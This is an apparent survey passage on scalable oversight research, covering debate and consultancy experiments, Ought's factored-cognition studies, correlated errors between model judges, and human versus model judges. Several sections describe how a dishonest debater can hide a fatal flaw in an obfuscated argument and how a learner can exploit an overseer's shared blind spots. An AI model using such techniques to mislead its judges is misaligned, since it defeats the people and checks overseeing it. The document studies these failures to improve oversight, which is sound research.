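Kenton and colleagues also used more capable models and updated all of the learner's parameters. Their word limit may matter most, since in their runs without it, the critic overwhelmed the judge on the harder problems too. No experiment has varied these features one at a time across the two set-ups.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal did no training in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026). They tested only whether a critic helps a weaker judge label a stronger model's answers correctly, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. For comparison, they had a single model defend its own answer without a critic. They scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct answers and recognising wrong ones.

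The critic raised this score by 7 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models and had no effect for the other two. Where it helped, it reduced the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 points. According to Elasky and colleagues, the critic helps only if it is better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong and the judge checks what it says.

In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the judge checked less and summarised the critic's objection instead. When gpt-oss-20B, a small open model, judged without a critic, it did its own verification in 67% to 82% of the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed. With a critic, it did so in 16% to 31%. An amplified system could have the same problem if a model overseer relies on a second copy's comment on a subanswer instead of checking the subanswer itself. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs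 are too few to establish a general rule. In their June update, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which adds mathematics problems, they say the judge must be above a certain level of capability to benefit.

The critics in this study received no reward, so they could agree with an answer without penalty, and their mistakes were mostly failures to object. Training by Kenton and colleagues turned an impartial critic into one that habitually objected, so a critic that passes this kind of test might not stay useful once it learns which behavior is rewarded. A solver's replies made no difference to the labels, but they helped the weakened judge in training. Elasky and colleagues warn that better labels don't guarantee a robust learner.

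### Mistakes that judge and learner share

A model overseer can miss an error that the learner never set out to hide, because the overseer would have made it too. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how often this is likely to happen. They started from an existing measure called error consistency:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

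Here c_obs is the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and c_exp is the share expected if their errors were independent. If the models' accuracies are a₁ and a₂, then c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂).

If two models each get 90 of 100 questions right and their errors are independent, we expect both to be right on 81 questions and both wrong on one, so the expected agreement, c_exp, is 0.82. If they are actually both right on 86 and both wrong on six, the observed agreement, c_obs, is 0.92, and k is (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56. A k of 0 means their errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and a k of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions.

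This measure counts two different wrong answers as agreement. Goel and colleagues' version, CAPA, counts agreement only when both models give the same answer, and can also account for the probability each model gives each option. Suppose the questions have four options and the two models choose the same wrong one on three of their six shared failures. Observed agreement is then 0.89. Chance agreement is 0.81 + 0.01/3, or about 0.813, because independent models that are both wrong would pick the same one of the three wrong options a third of the time. The score is about 0.41.

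Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models, with no answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own. This pattern remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%. Earlier studies had found that models favor their own outputs, and a common remedy is to use a different model as judge. These results suggest that a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes.

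They then compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Question difficulty explained little of the trend. The evidence is correlational, and because it comes from multiple-choice questions, it may not apply to long written answers.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* shows how shared mistakes distort a judge's grades. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. A judge that grades by its own answers will accept the wrong answers it shares with another model, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company. It underrates stronger models because it rejects their correct answers to questions it gets wrong. In amplification, the learner is meant to overtake the overseer,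 so a model overseer could accept the mistakes they share while rejecting the learner's improvements.

Newer models still share errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI as judges. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the average correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the researchers' measure, the three provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Ten judgments from five smaller open models, each given two prompts, were equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another kind of automated judge and found that the two agreed with each other more than with the reference labels. The language models also repeated nearly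 all of the other judge's confident errors.

In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of leading models and small ones were only weakly correlated, at 0.07. A much weaker overseer may therefore share fewer of the learner's blind spots than an equally capable one would. But it would also make many more mistakes of its own, and a learner exploits those mistakes in training. Goel and colleagues found a related benefit when weak models trained strong ones, as the strong model gained more on tasks where the two made different mistakes.

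### What a person might catch

A human overseer has learned partly from sources other than text, and so may catch errors that a model overseer shares with the learner. Suppose the learner and a model overseer were both trained on many planning documents with optimistic ridership forecasts for new rail lines. The learner's forecast is too high, and the overseer accepts it. A human planner who had watched two such lines open half-empty might question it at once. The experiment would record no objection, and nobody would see the mistake without an answer key.

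Kenton and colleagues raise a version of this caveat. Their judge and learner have similar architectures and training data, and they write that a gap between people and superhuman AI "may involve qualitatively different failure modes". A human judge could be harder or easier to mislead than Flash Lite. A person reading the letter problem might remember that post arrives at all hours, and might be suspicious of a solution that announces the judge's approval. But that person might give up halfway through a page of algebra that Flash Lite would have checked line by line.

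People don't offer a fully independent check either. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) compared people with 46 open-weight models on everyday reasoning problems and found that changing a single word, or putting the same problem in a different setting, could lead both to make similar mistakes. A human overseer would probably miss some of the errors that a model misses, and a learner trained against people can learn to mislead them too. To measure how much their blind spots overlap, researchers would have to give people and models the same answers to judge, including answers from a learner already trained against one of the two groups.

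## What happened when people did the decomposing?

The 2018 experiments relied on the assumption that an overseer can split a hard question into parts that helpers can answer without seeing the whole. When people tried this, they sometimes succeeded, but slowly and with many mistakes. The strongest results came from studies in which a fixed procedure or a language model split the question and people judged or repaired the parts.

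### Ten minutes or ninety seconds per person

Ought, a non-profit research lab, began testing the assumption with people in 2018. It studied factored cognition, the idea that a group can do complex thinking even if each member sees only a small part of the problem. The experiments used no machine learning, so people also played the part of the learner.

In the Relay experiments, programmers took turns at puzzles that required both mathematics and code. Each person worked for ten minutes, then left notes and code for the next. Ought (2018) reported that 281 turns on 40 puzzles, about 47 hours of work, produced four solutions. Limited time may explain some of the failures, since a programmer working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes for a puzzle and the average puzzle received only about 70. Some of the volunteers couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so Ought couldn't tell how many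 failures came from splitting up the work. In the longest chain, 41 programmers worked on one puzzle and a one-line bug remained at the end, probably because ten minutes was too short to understand the program and find it.

The other experiments were closer to amplification. Groups of 7 to 10 people, mostly from AI research organisations, held seven one-hour sessions, nearly all on reading comprehension questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test. A participant usually had 90 seconds to either answer a question or write subquestions for others to answer. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took a group at least one or two hours.

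This overhead, which distillation is meant to remove, seriously hindered the experiment with people, and the groups solved only a few of the questions they attempted. Ought therefore brought in "oracles", participants who could read everything and had no time limit, to answer the subquestions that seemed least informative. This saved hours, but it assumed that people could have decomposed those subquestions too.

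The time limit also made people frantic, and Ought became more optimistic about limiting the number of characters each person could read and write. Ought tentatively concluded that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

### Why practice did not produce good strategies

In March 2019, Ought stopped having people produce answers by decomposition and had them evaluate answers instead. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives several reasons, including that answering any interesting question took enormous decomposition trees and that checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with a Sudoku.

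In the new set-up, two experts read an album review and gave rival answers to a question about it, such as what the reviewer thought of the album. One expert was honest and the other tried to mislead. The judge could read at most 650 characters, too few for the review, and could ask the experts up to six questions. Each question produced another pair of rival answers, which went to a new judge. Nobody could fake a quotation, so quotations served the same purpose as the primitive questions in 2018.

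These trees also grew out of control. In one extreme case, 22 people worked on 195 assignments over more than two months without answering the original question.

Ought had expected people to find good ways of asking questions as they tried to win. Instead, many of the tactics they invented depended on the rules of the game and on music reviews, and Ought's own staff found it hard to do better. The lab concluded that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would have to concentrate on developing strategies. It now looked as if someone would have to work out how to do the overseer's job and teach it to others, whereas the programmers of 2018 could start from textbook methods.

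Ought also tried training a model to copy people's decompositions, which is what the human predictor does. For example, a person estimating how many cells a tiny frog has might ask for the volume of the frog and the volume of one cell, then divide. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, matched people's steps 15% of the time, and Ought had to put the examples into a rigid format to reach that rate. A current model would presumably do much better, though not perfectly, since people split the same question in different ways.

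### Judging an argument one step at a time

In January 2020, Ought followed with its most complete experiment, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, which tested whether people could tell true claims about a film review from false ones when each person saw only one step of the argument.

An Ought employee read a review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, choosing one whose truth or falsehood they could be at least 90% sure of. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The employee then supported the claim with subclaims, and the subclaims with quotations. A second person who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

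People chose the decomposition, and at least four participants judged each step by giving a probability that it held. Some judged whether the quotations supported a subclaim, and others judged whether the subclaims, if true, supported the main claim. A program then combined the verdicts using a fixed rule that accepted the claim only if every step passed.

The team collected 2,722 judgments. It compared the full arguments, which had about four steps each, with two simpler versions.

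| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| One step of an argument with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

These figures overstate how well the method worked, because Ought picked the pass mark for each row after seeing the data, aiming for few false acceptances. In the last row, a step passed if roughly the most sceptical judge rated it above 23%. When the team required a median rating above 75%, accuracy fell to 55%, compared with 51% for rejecting every claim. Judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also leaned towards belief, with an average rating above 50% even for most of the false claims.

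### The mistakes people made

To study the mistakes, the team used a moderately strict rule that passed a step if about three quarters of its judges thought it more likely true than not. Under this rule, the procedure accepted nine false claims and rejected twelve true ones.

In eight of the nine false acceptances, the judges overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the review discussed the film's politics and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread. But the reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history, not its politics. The person writing the rebuttal could use only quotations, and no quotation could show that the evidence was missing.

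The claim could pass only if most judges of a step missed the gap. These were therefore systematic errors in the sense used for scripted overseers, and more votes would not have removed them.

Short quotations could also mislead. Phrases such as "slumming brats" made a film about people in their twenties sound like one about high-school students. The evidence against that reading was scattered across a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, but a rebuttal could contain only 200. As the team put it, a false claim might look more than 60% likely given the quotation but less than 10% likely given the whole text.

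The evidence for the rejected true claims was often indirect. One reviewer never said outright that a film was good, but spent a paragraph sympathetically describing its heroine's bad days, and no single sentence in it conveyed much. In eight of the 12 cases, the people who built the argument also contributed to the rejection by making mistakes that the hand-coded overseers of 2018 couldn't make, such as writing a vague claim or an overly specific subclaim.

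Ought called the study exploratory and listed its flaws. The person who wrote a claim also built its argument, knew the purpose of the study, and was told to choose claims that suited an argument with subclaims. Some participants had seen other steps of the same argument, although the team excluded judgments when participants reported this. The instructions to judges also changed slightly during the study.

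The results don't show whether the subclaims helped. This is the most important gap for amplification, which needs each added level to contribute something. The last two rows of the table differ by four percentage points, and some judges in the last row had more text to read.

### The follow-up that did not appear

Owain Evans, one of the researchers, announced the results in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020). Wei Dai, a frequent participant in alignment discussions, later asked there whether this had been Ought's final update, but nobody replied. Dai wrote that the results did not seem very conclusive and that the further experiments Ought had talked about had not appeared.

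Ought's later posts are about forecasting and Elicit, an AI research assistant. The lab kept working on decomposition, but had models do the steps. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) describe how a developer splits a task among calls to a language model, compares the output with known answers, finds the step that failed and rewrites it. Accuracy at describing the placebo in a clinical trial rose from 25% to 65%. The developer designs the decomposition in advance, using an answer key, so the role is closer to programming the 2018 overseer than to being an overseer.

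The lack of a follow-up is only weak evidence against amplification. The proposal relies on trees far larger than a group of volunteers can fill, so a small group's failure at a task such as the hardest exercise in a textbook wouldn't show that a huge tree must also fail. Ought expected to need automation and stored answers to recurring subquestions before its trees could grow large enough.

If this defence is right, the experiments were also too small to give the proposal much support. The defence doesn't apply to the modest assumption from 2018 that an overseer with several helpers does at least slightly better than one helper alone, because a small group can test that assumption.

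### A fixed tree with human judgments at every level

In the largest experiment with human judgments throughout a decomposition, a simple program rather than people divided up the task, which avoided Ought's difficulties. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels. The program cut each book into passages. The model summarised each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book.

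People supplied the training signal by writing summaries for the model to imitate and comparing pairs of its summaries to train a reward model. Above the bottom level, they judged a summary only against the shorter summaries it was based on. This made the work affordable. Wu and colleagues estimate that each judgment would have cost more than 50 times as much if people had read the whole book first.

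The researchers describe their method as a form of iterated amplification in which the decomposition is fixed and training starts at the bottom of the tree. They did not distil the whole tree into one model that summarises a book in a single step. The labellers therefore did two of the overseer's jobs, judging and combining, in a task where every subquestion is a request to summarise some text.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries received a 6, and over 15% received a 5. Human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but on average the model's summaries were much worse and often read like lists of events.

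Ratings for whole books were also lower than ratings at any single level of the tree. Each summary could accurately describe the text directly below it while the final summary strayed from the book. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he proposed marriage. A labeller one level up, reading only the summaries, would have had no reason to suspect an error.

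Other information disappears even when no one makes a mistake. A novel may show growing resentment through dozens of small details, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme is missing from the summary of the whole book. Wu and colleagues suggest that a learned decomposition might solve some of these problems, but perhaps not this one.

More training on the upper levels of the tree did not help. A model trained only on the first group of passages and the summary combining them did about as well as models trained on the whole tree, and the last whole-tree model did worse than the one before it. The researchers suspect that errors from the lower levels compound, and that each round of training changes the summaries that the upper levels receive. In the 2018 puzzles, by contrast, primitive questions kept the bottom level correct.

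### Arguments with a flaw that neither side can find

A fixed procedure can lose information, but nobody can steer it to mislead, as people can when they choose their own subquestions. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems in which people played the debaters and the judges. The dishonest debater could often construct a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but the honest one could say only that each step had a small chance of being wrong, which a dishonest debater can also say about a sound argument.

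Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated argument problem and show how to construct an example in logic. Someone defending a false claim F picks a claim A that is as likely to be true as false, then asserts both A and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these assertions is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. Applying the same trick to each assertion gives four, of which one is false, and nobody knows which. After ten rounds there are 1,024 assertions, and a judge who checks one at random has a less than 0.1% chance of finding the false one.

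The honest physics arguments were also long. Two had reached around 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out, and a judge often needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side. However, the researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the dishonest arguments, so it is uncertain how widespread the problem is.

They also had trouble finding suitable judges. Workers from an online platform were often inattentive or reasoned poorly, so the researchers accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but got at least one easy physics question wrong. This selected for careful readers who still needed the debate.

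### Why a hand-coded task would not reveal the problem

A program can show that 91 isn't prime without finding its factors. For any prime p above 2, dividing 2ᵖ⁻¹ by p leaves a remainder of 1, but dividing 2⁹⁰ by 91 leaves 64. The program can compute this remainder by repeatedly halving the exponent, much as the 2018 program did for repeated shuffles. A learner trained with the primality program would meet only subquestions it could learn to answer, and the experiment would probably succeed.

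A dishonest debater would split the question differently, claiming that 91 has no factor from 2 to 5 and none from 6 to 9. (Larger numbers don't matter, because if 91 has a factor above 9, it also has one below.) The second claim is false because 7 × 13 = 91, and anyone can find the error. If the number is the product of two primes hundreds of digits long, a test of this kind still shows quickly that it has factors. But no publicly known method lets an ordinary computer find them in reasonable time, so neither debater can say which range contains one.

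An overseer could choose the second decomposition in good faith, because it is logically correct and works for small numbers. In a comment on the post, one of its authors explains that the equivalent problem for amplification is a decomposition containing questions the learner can't answer. The resulting tree may look like a good one, and sometimes the only way to tell the difference is to work through the whole tree. The 2018 tasks didn't have this problem because their designers had chosen rules that lead to learnable subquestions.

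### A reply from theory

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposed a protocol in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a subclaim and bets that its probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until a person can judge one directly.

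Suppose one of four subclaims is false, and neither the prover nor the estimator can identify it. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. If the prover bets that one of these figures is too low, it gains 0.25 when the subclaim is true and loses 0.75 when it is false. The first happens three times as often, so the prover gains nothing on average. Betting that a figure is too high also gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, in general, an estimator can limit a dishonest prover to very small gains using computation comparable to the prover's.

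The protocol also rejects some correct arguments. An honest prover is sure to win only with a stable argument. In a stable argument, if each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, where ρ is a modest number. For instance, if two thirds of studies find that a drug works, removing the majority would require overturning a quarter of the positive studies, so ρ = 4. If a conclusion requires all of q subclaims to be true, ρ = q.

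An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, where d is the number of levels. With five levels, that is 1/64 for ρ = 2 but one millionth for ρ = 10. The smaller this reward, the more computation the estimator needs to keep dishonest gains below it. Many of the honest physics arguments depended on every step in a long list being right, so the protocol might reject them along with the dishonest ones.

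A July 2026 revision corrects the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The theory still treats human judgment of the smallest claims as ground truth, but the film-review judges disagreed a great deal about claims that were already small.

### Decompositions that a model writes for people

In *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had a model divide programs into parts for people to repair. Thirty programmers, 19 of them non-experts, spent 177 hours in all trying to fix faulty solutions that GPT-4 had written for contest problems. Some received the original program, and others received a version that GPT-4 had divided into small functions, each with its own purpose. The divided version had to give the same outputs as the original on test cases, so dividing the program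 didn't fix it for them.

| Programmers | Fully repaired, original program | Fully repaired, divided program |
|---|---|---|
| Non-experts | 30.0% | 63.3% |
| Experts | 56.7% | 90.0% |

Non-experts solved more than twice as many problems with the divided programs as without them, and reached the same partial accuracy in 12 minutes instead of 40. The often-quoted gain of 33.3% is in percentage points and amounts to about ten problems, since there were only 30 in the test. Non-experts with the divided programs did at least as well as experts without them. The divided programs helped little on easy problems.

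The team chose among ways of dividing a program by measuring how much each had helped earlier programmers. Their score, called assistive value, adds up the quality of the program over the whole repair session:

η = ∫₀ᵀ eval(Aₜ) dt

Here Aₜ is the program after t minutes of repair, eval is the share of tests it passes, and T is the length of the session. Suppose a program passes half its tests until someone fixes it completely. In a one-hour session, a fix after 10 minutes scores 55 and a fix after 40 minutes scores 40. GPT-4's prompt contained pairs of more and less helpful examples, along with programmers' comments on what had helped. GPT-4 used these to criticise, revise and rank new versions.

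When people guessed which of two versions would be more helpful, they were right 49.5% of the time, about chance. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much weaker model than GPT-4, was right 62.5% of the time after seeing examples of past repairs. This casts some doubt on a method that relies on people to choose the decomposition. But dividing up a finished program is a different task from choosing subquestions about a transit system, and Wen, Zhong and colleagues could measure helpfulness with automatic tests, while few open questions have a comparable measure.

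Their programmers could also run the code to see what each piece did, which readers of a written argument can't do. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people answered multiple-choice questions about how the steps in a model's written reasoning depended on one another. They chose the right answer from four options 29% of the time, and their response times showed no sign that they had stopped trying. A person who receives a model's decomposition may therefore misunderstand how its parts fit together.

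### Which part of the job is hard for people?

Most of these experiments gave people several jobs at once or took one job away from them, so it is hard to tell where people struggle most. *Multi-Hop Question Answering* (2025) tests the jobs separately, using questions that require several facts. In one task, participants rewrite a question as a series of simpler ones. In another, they answer simpler questions prepared by the researchers. In a third, they also receive the answers and only have to combine them. Amplification researchers could use the same design to find out whether a failure came from choosing the subquestions, answering them, or combining the answers.

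Larger studies remain scarce. In May 2026, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* said that empirical validation of methods for supervising more capable AI systems was still limited.

Even a well-chosen subquestion may have no answer that people agree on. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that current protocols assume one person can judge each subtask clearly and correctly. In its example, a reviewer must decide how relevant an experiment on one AI model is to whether a newer model is scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals). Experts may disagree about this however finely the question is split. Splitting a task still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often this is true in safety research is an open question.

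## Do people and models give the same result in the same experiment?

When people and language models hold the same role, their results often agree on which of two oversight methods works better, but rarely on how much better. In the most recent large comparison, debate helped people but made little difference to most of the models. The closest tests come from debate and from checking finished solutions, where the overseer only judges, so applying their results to an overseer who chooses subquestions is an inference. The website-specification study is the most similar to decomposition, but a model chose the questions and the simulated and real clients only answered them.

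### A story that only the debaters can read

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), people and GPT-4 Turbo, then a leading model, judged debates about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters, also GPT-4 Turbo, argued for three rounds, and a selection step kept the most persuasive of 16 drafts of each argument. A tool marked quotations as verified when they matched the text exactly.

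Khan and colleagues began with 30 human judges, kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and explained their verdicts best, and had them practice in trial rounds for five weeks before the final test of 47 questions.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead over consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | 10 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 22 points |

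The methods ranked in the same order with human and model judges, and debate added 28 points to the unaided score with both. But consultancy added 18 points for people and only 6 for the model. An experimenter who used only the model judge would have chosen the right method but overestimated its lead over consultancy, measuring 22 points instead of 10.

Results matched less well between people and models in finer comparisons. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, letting the judge question the debaters did not change human judges' accuracy, but it lowered the accuracy of every model judge tested. Khan and colleagues also used the Elo system to rate debaters by how often they persuaded model judges. A version of Claude 2.1 scored 79 and a version of GPT-3.5 scored −60, a gap at which the higher-rated debater should win 69% of the time. With human judges, the two produced very similar results.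 Khan and colleagues conclude that people and models differ in what persuades them.

To make a model judge more like a person, Khan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from debates between people. The model became more accurate when trained only on the right answers, but less accurate when trained to imitate the human judges' written reasoning.

In this 2024 study, people beat the models under every method, and the judges could not have known the answers without help. In later studies, model judges matched or beat people.

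### Equal accuracy, different verdicts

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate and consultancy on COVID-19, a topic on which people already had opinions. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views and half with sceptical ones, to judge claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources. Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised people's accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy left it about the same (61.4% before and 60.0% after). In the published version, they add climate claims and report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points.

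Model judges also did better with debate. GPT-4o scored 69.8%, almost exactly the human score, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.7%. But Qwen scored 19 points higher with debate than with consultancy, about twice the difference for people on the COVID-19 claims. As in the earlier study, the same method worked better for people and models, but the size of its advantage differed.

People and models also disagreed often despite their matching scores. When a model without a persona judged the same debates as the people, its verdict matched theirs only 67.9% of the time. Two judges who are each right about 70% of the time, with independent errors, would agree on 58% of true-or-false claims. The observed agreement is about 0.24 on the error-consistency scale that Goel and colleagues started from, much closer to chance overlap than to identical errors. A learner trained against the model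 would therefore encounter different weak spots from one trained against the people, even though the two judges are about equally accurate.

Rahman and colleagues then gave GPT-4o personas that matched the participants' age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. Accuracy after a debate rose to 77.3%, or 78.5% when the debaters knew the persona. They see this as a sign that such judges could supervise advanced models. But the persona judge was a worse substitute for the participants than the plain model was. It was right more often than the people it imitated, and it agreed with them 66.1% of the time, slightly less often than the plain model. In consultancy, personas brought the model closer to people, raising agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%. Personas can therefore make a model more like people under one method but not under another, which distorts a comparison between the two methods.

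Results also differed between groups of people. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of participants with mainstream views from 63.4% to 55.9% but raised sceptics' accuracy from 59.3% to 64.3%. Debate's lead was 15.2 points in the mainstream group and 4.7 points among sceptics, where it was not statistically significant. A model that matched the overall human average might still match neither group.

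### Scientific topics that few people know

In the third study, published in October 2026, Carro and colleagues wanted topics on which people had only weak opinions, so they picked ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs and images of black holes. They wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair, about American policy in the 1970s, the true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. The false one is that it funded exploratory research and then gave up on such flights as unworkable.

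Each judge chose a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, read a debate or took part in a consultancy, and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in turns of up to 100 words. It had to argue from a general position as well as for its assigned statement. When defending the false statement about American policy, for example, it had to maintain throughout that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

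People recruited online made the 507 human judgments, which were divided among five conditions. In the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a significant gain after correction for multiple tests. In the consultancy group, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73. A third group read a debate on one statement and then answered a question about a related statement. Their accuracy was 58.4%, not significantly better than guessing.

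The groups were small, with 92 people in the debate condition, 80 in consultancy and 89 in the third, so a score of 57.6% has a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The final scores for debate and consultancy differ by 9 points, which could easily be chance. Stronger evidence of a difference comes from how people changed their answers. After a debate, 19 of the 54 people who had been wrong switched to the right answer, and only 4 of the 38 who had been right switched to the wrong one. After consultancy, people abandoned right and wrong answers at almost the same rate.

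Two other groups, of 127 and 105 people, also read a debate and judged it alone before joining a discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11.0 and 3.8 points, but neither gain was significant after correction. Across all three groups, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This gain of about 10 points is probably a better estimate of how much debate improved people's accuracy here than the headline figure of 16.

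### How the starting point affects the comparison

Some of the more than 75,000 model judgments came from models with no assigned belief. These models scored far higher than the people at the start, presumably because the facts were in their training data. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, the only significant gain among them. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, which was not significant. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Carro and colleagues report. Models judged each debate in both argument orders, so their counts are larger than the number of separate questions.

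| Judge | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
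| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 7 of 30 (23%) | 22 of 162 (14%) |

Claude Sonnet 4 lost right answers in debate at about the same rate as people did, but it started with far more of them, so it lost many more points. If their starting scores had been swapped, debate would have seemed to harm people and help the model. Starting at 85.3% with their own rates of switching, people would have lost 9.0 points and gained 5.2, ending at about 81.5%. Claude Sonnet 4, starting at 41.3% with its own rates, would have ended at about 47.5%.

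This calculation assumes that switching rates don't depend on knowledge, which is unlikely. Someone who knows an answer should be harder to talk out of it than someone who guessed, so well-informed people might have lost fewer right answers. Even so, a rise in one group and a fall in the other is weak evidence that people and models respond differently to arguments. A better comparison would use questions on which both groups start at the same accuracy.

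Some differences between the judges remain after this adjustment. Claude Sonnet 4 corrected only 18% of its wrong answers, about half the human rate, though the sample is small (5 of 28). GPT-5.2 corrected its mistakes somewhat more often than people did and almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one. Models therefore vary too much to treat as one group when comparing them with people, and the paper's title, which contrasts humans with weaker AI models, oversimplifies its results.

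Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This would explain why GPT-4 Turbo gained so much in the story debates, where it couldn't have known the answers, and why models that already knew most of the science gained little. They also note that the gap in ability between judge and debater was probably largest when the judges were people, but they did not vary that gap directly.

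Three small open models did worse after debates, and for two of them much of the drop came from the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.3% when the argument for the true statement came first and 42.4% when it came second. Gemma-3-4B showed a similar gap. In the story debates, the order made little difference to people. An experimenter who used Llama as the judge and always put the true side second would have found that debate made judgments much worse, which would probably not have happened with human judges.

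### An assigned belief can act as an instruction

To bring the models' starting accuracy closer to that of people, Carro and colleagues put a general belief in the models' instructions, which was true for half the judgments and false for the other half. Claude Sonnet 4's average starting accuracy fell to about 52%, close to the human level. But that average combined about 91% with a true belief and 13% with a false one. Among people who read the main debate, the corresponding figures were 62% and 20%.

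The comparison is clearest for judges with a false general belief. The people already held theirs, while the models received one in the prompt.

| Judge with a false belief | Before | After | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.0% | 44.4% | 13 of 36 | 2 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% | 13 of 172 | 23 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% | 6 of 165 | 28 of 33 |
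| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% | 42 of 163 | 24 of 35 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% | 12 of 186 | 9 of 12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% | 40 of 191 | 7 of 7 |

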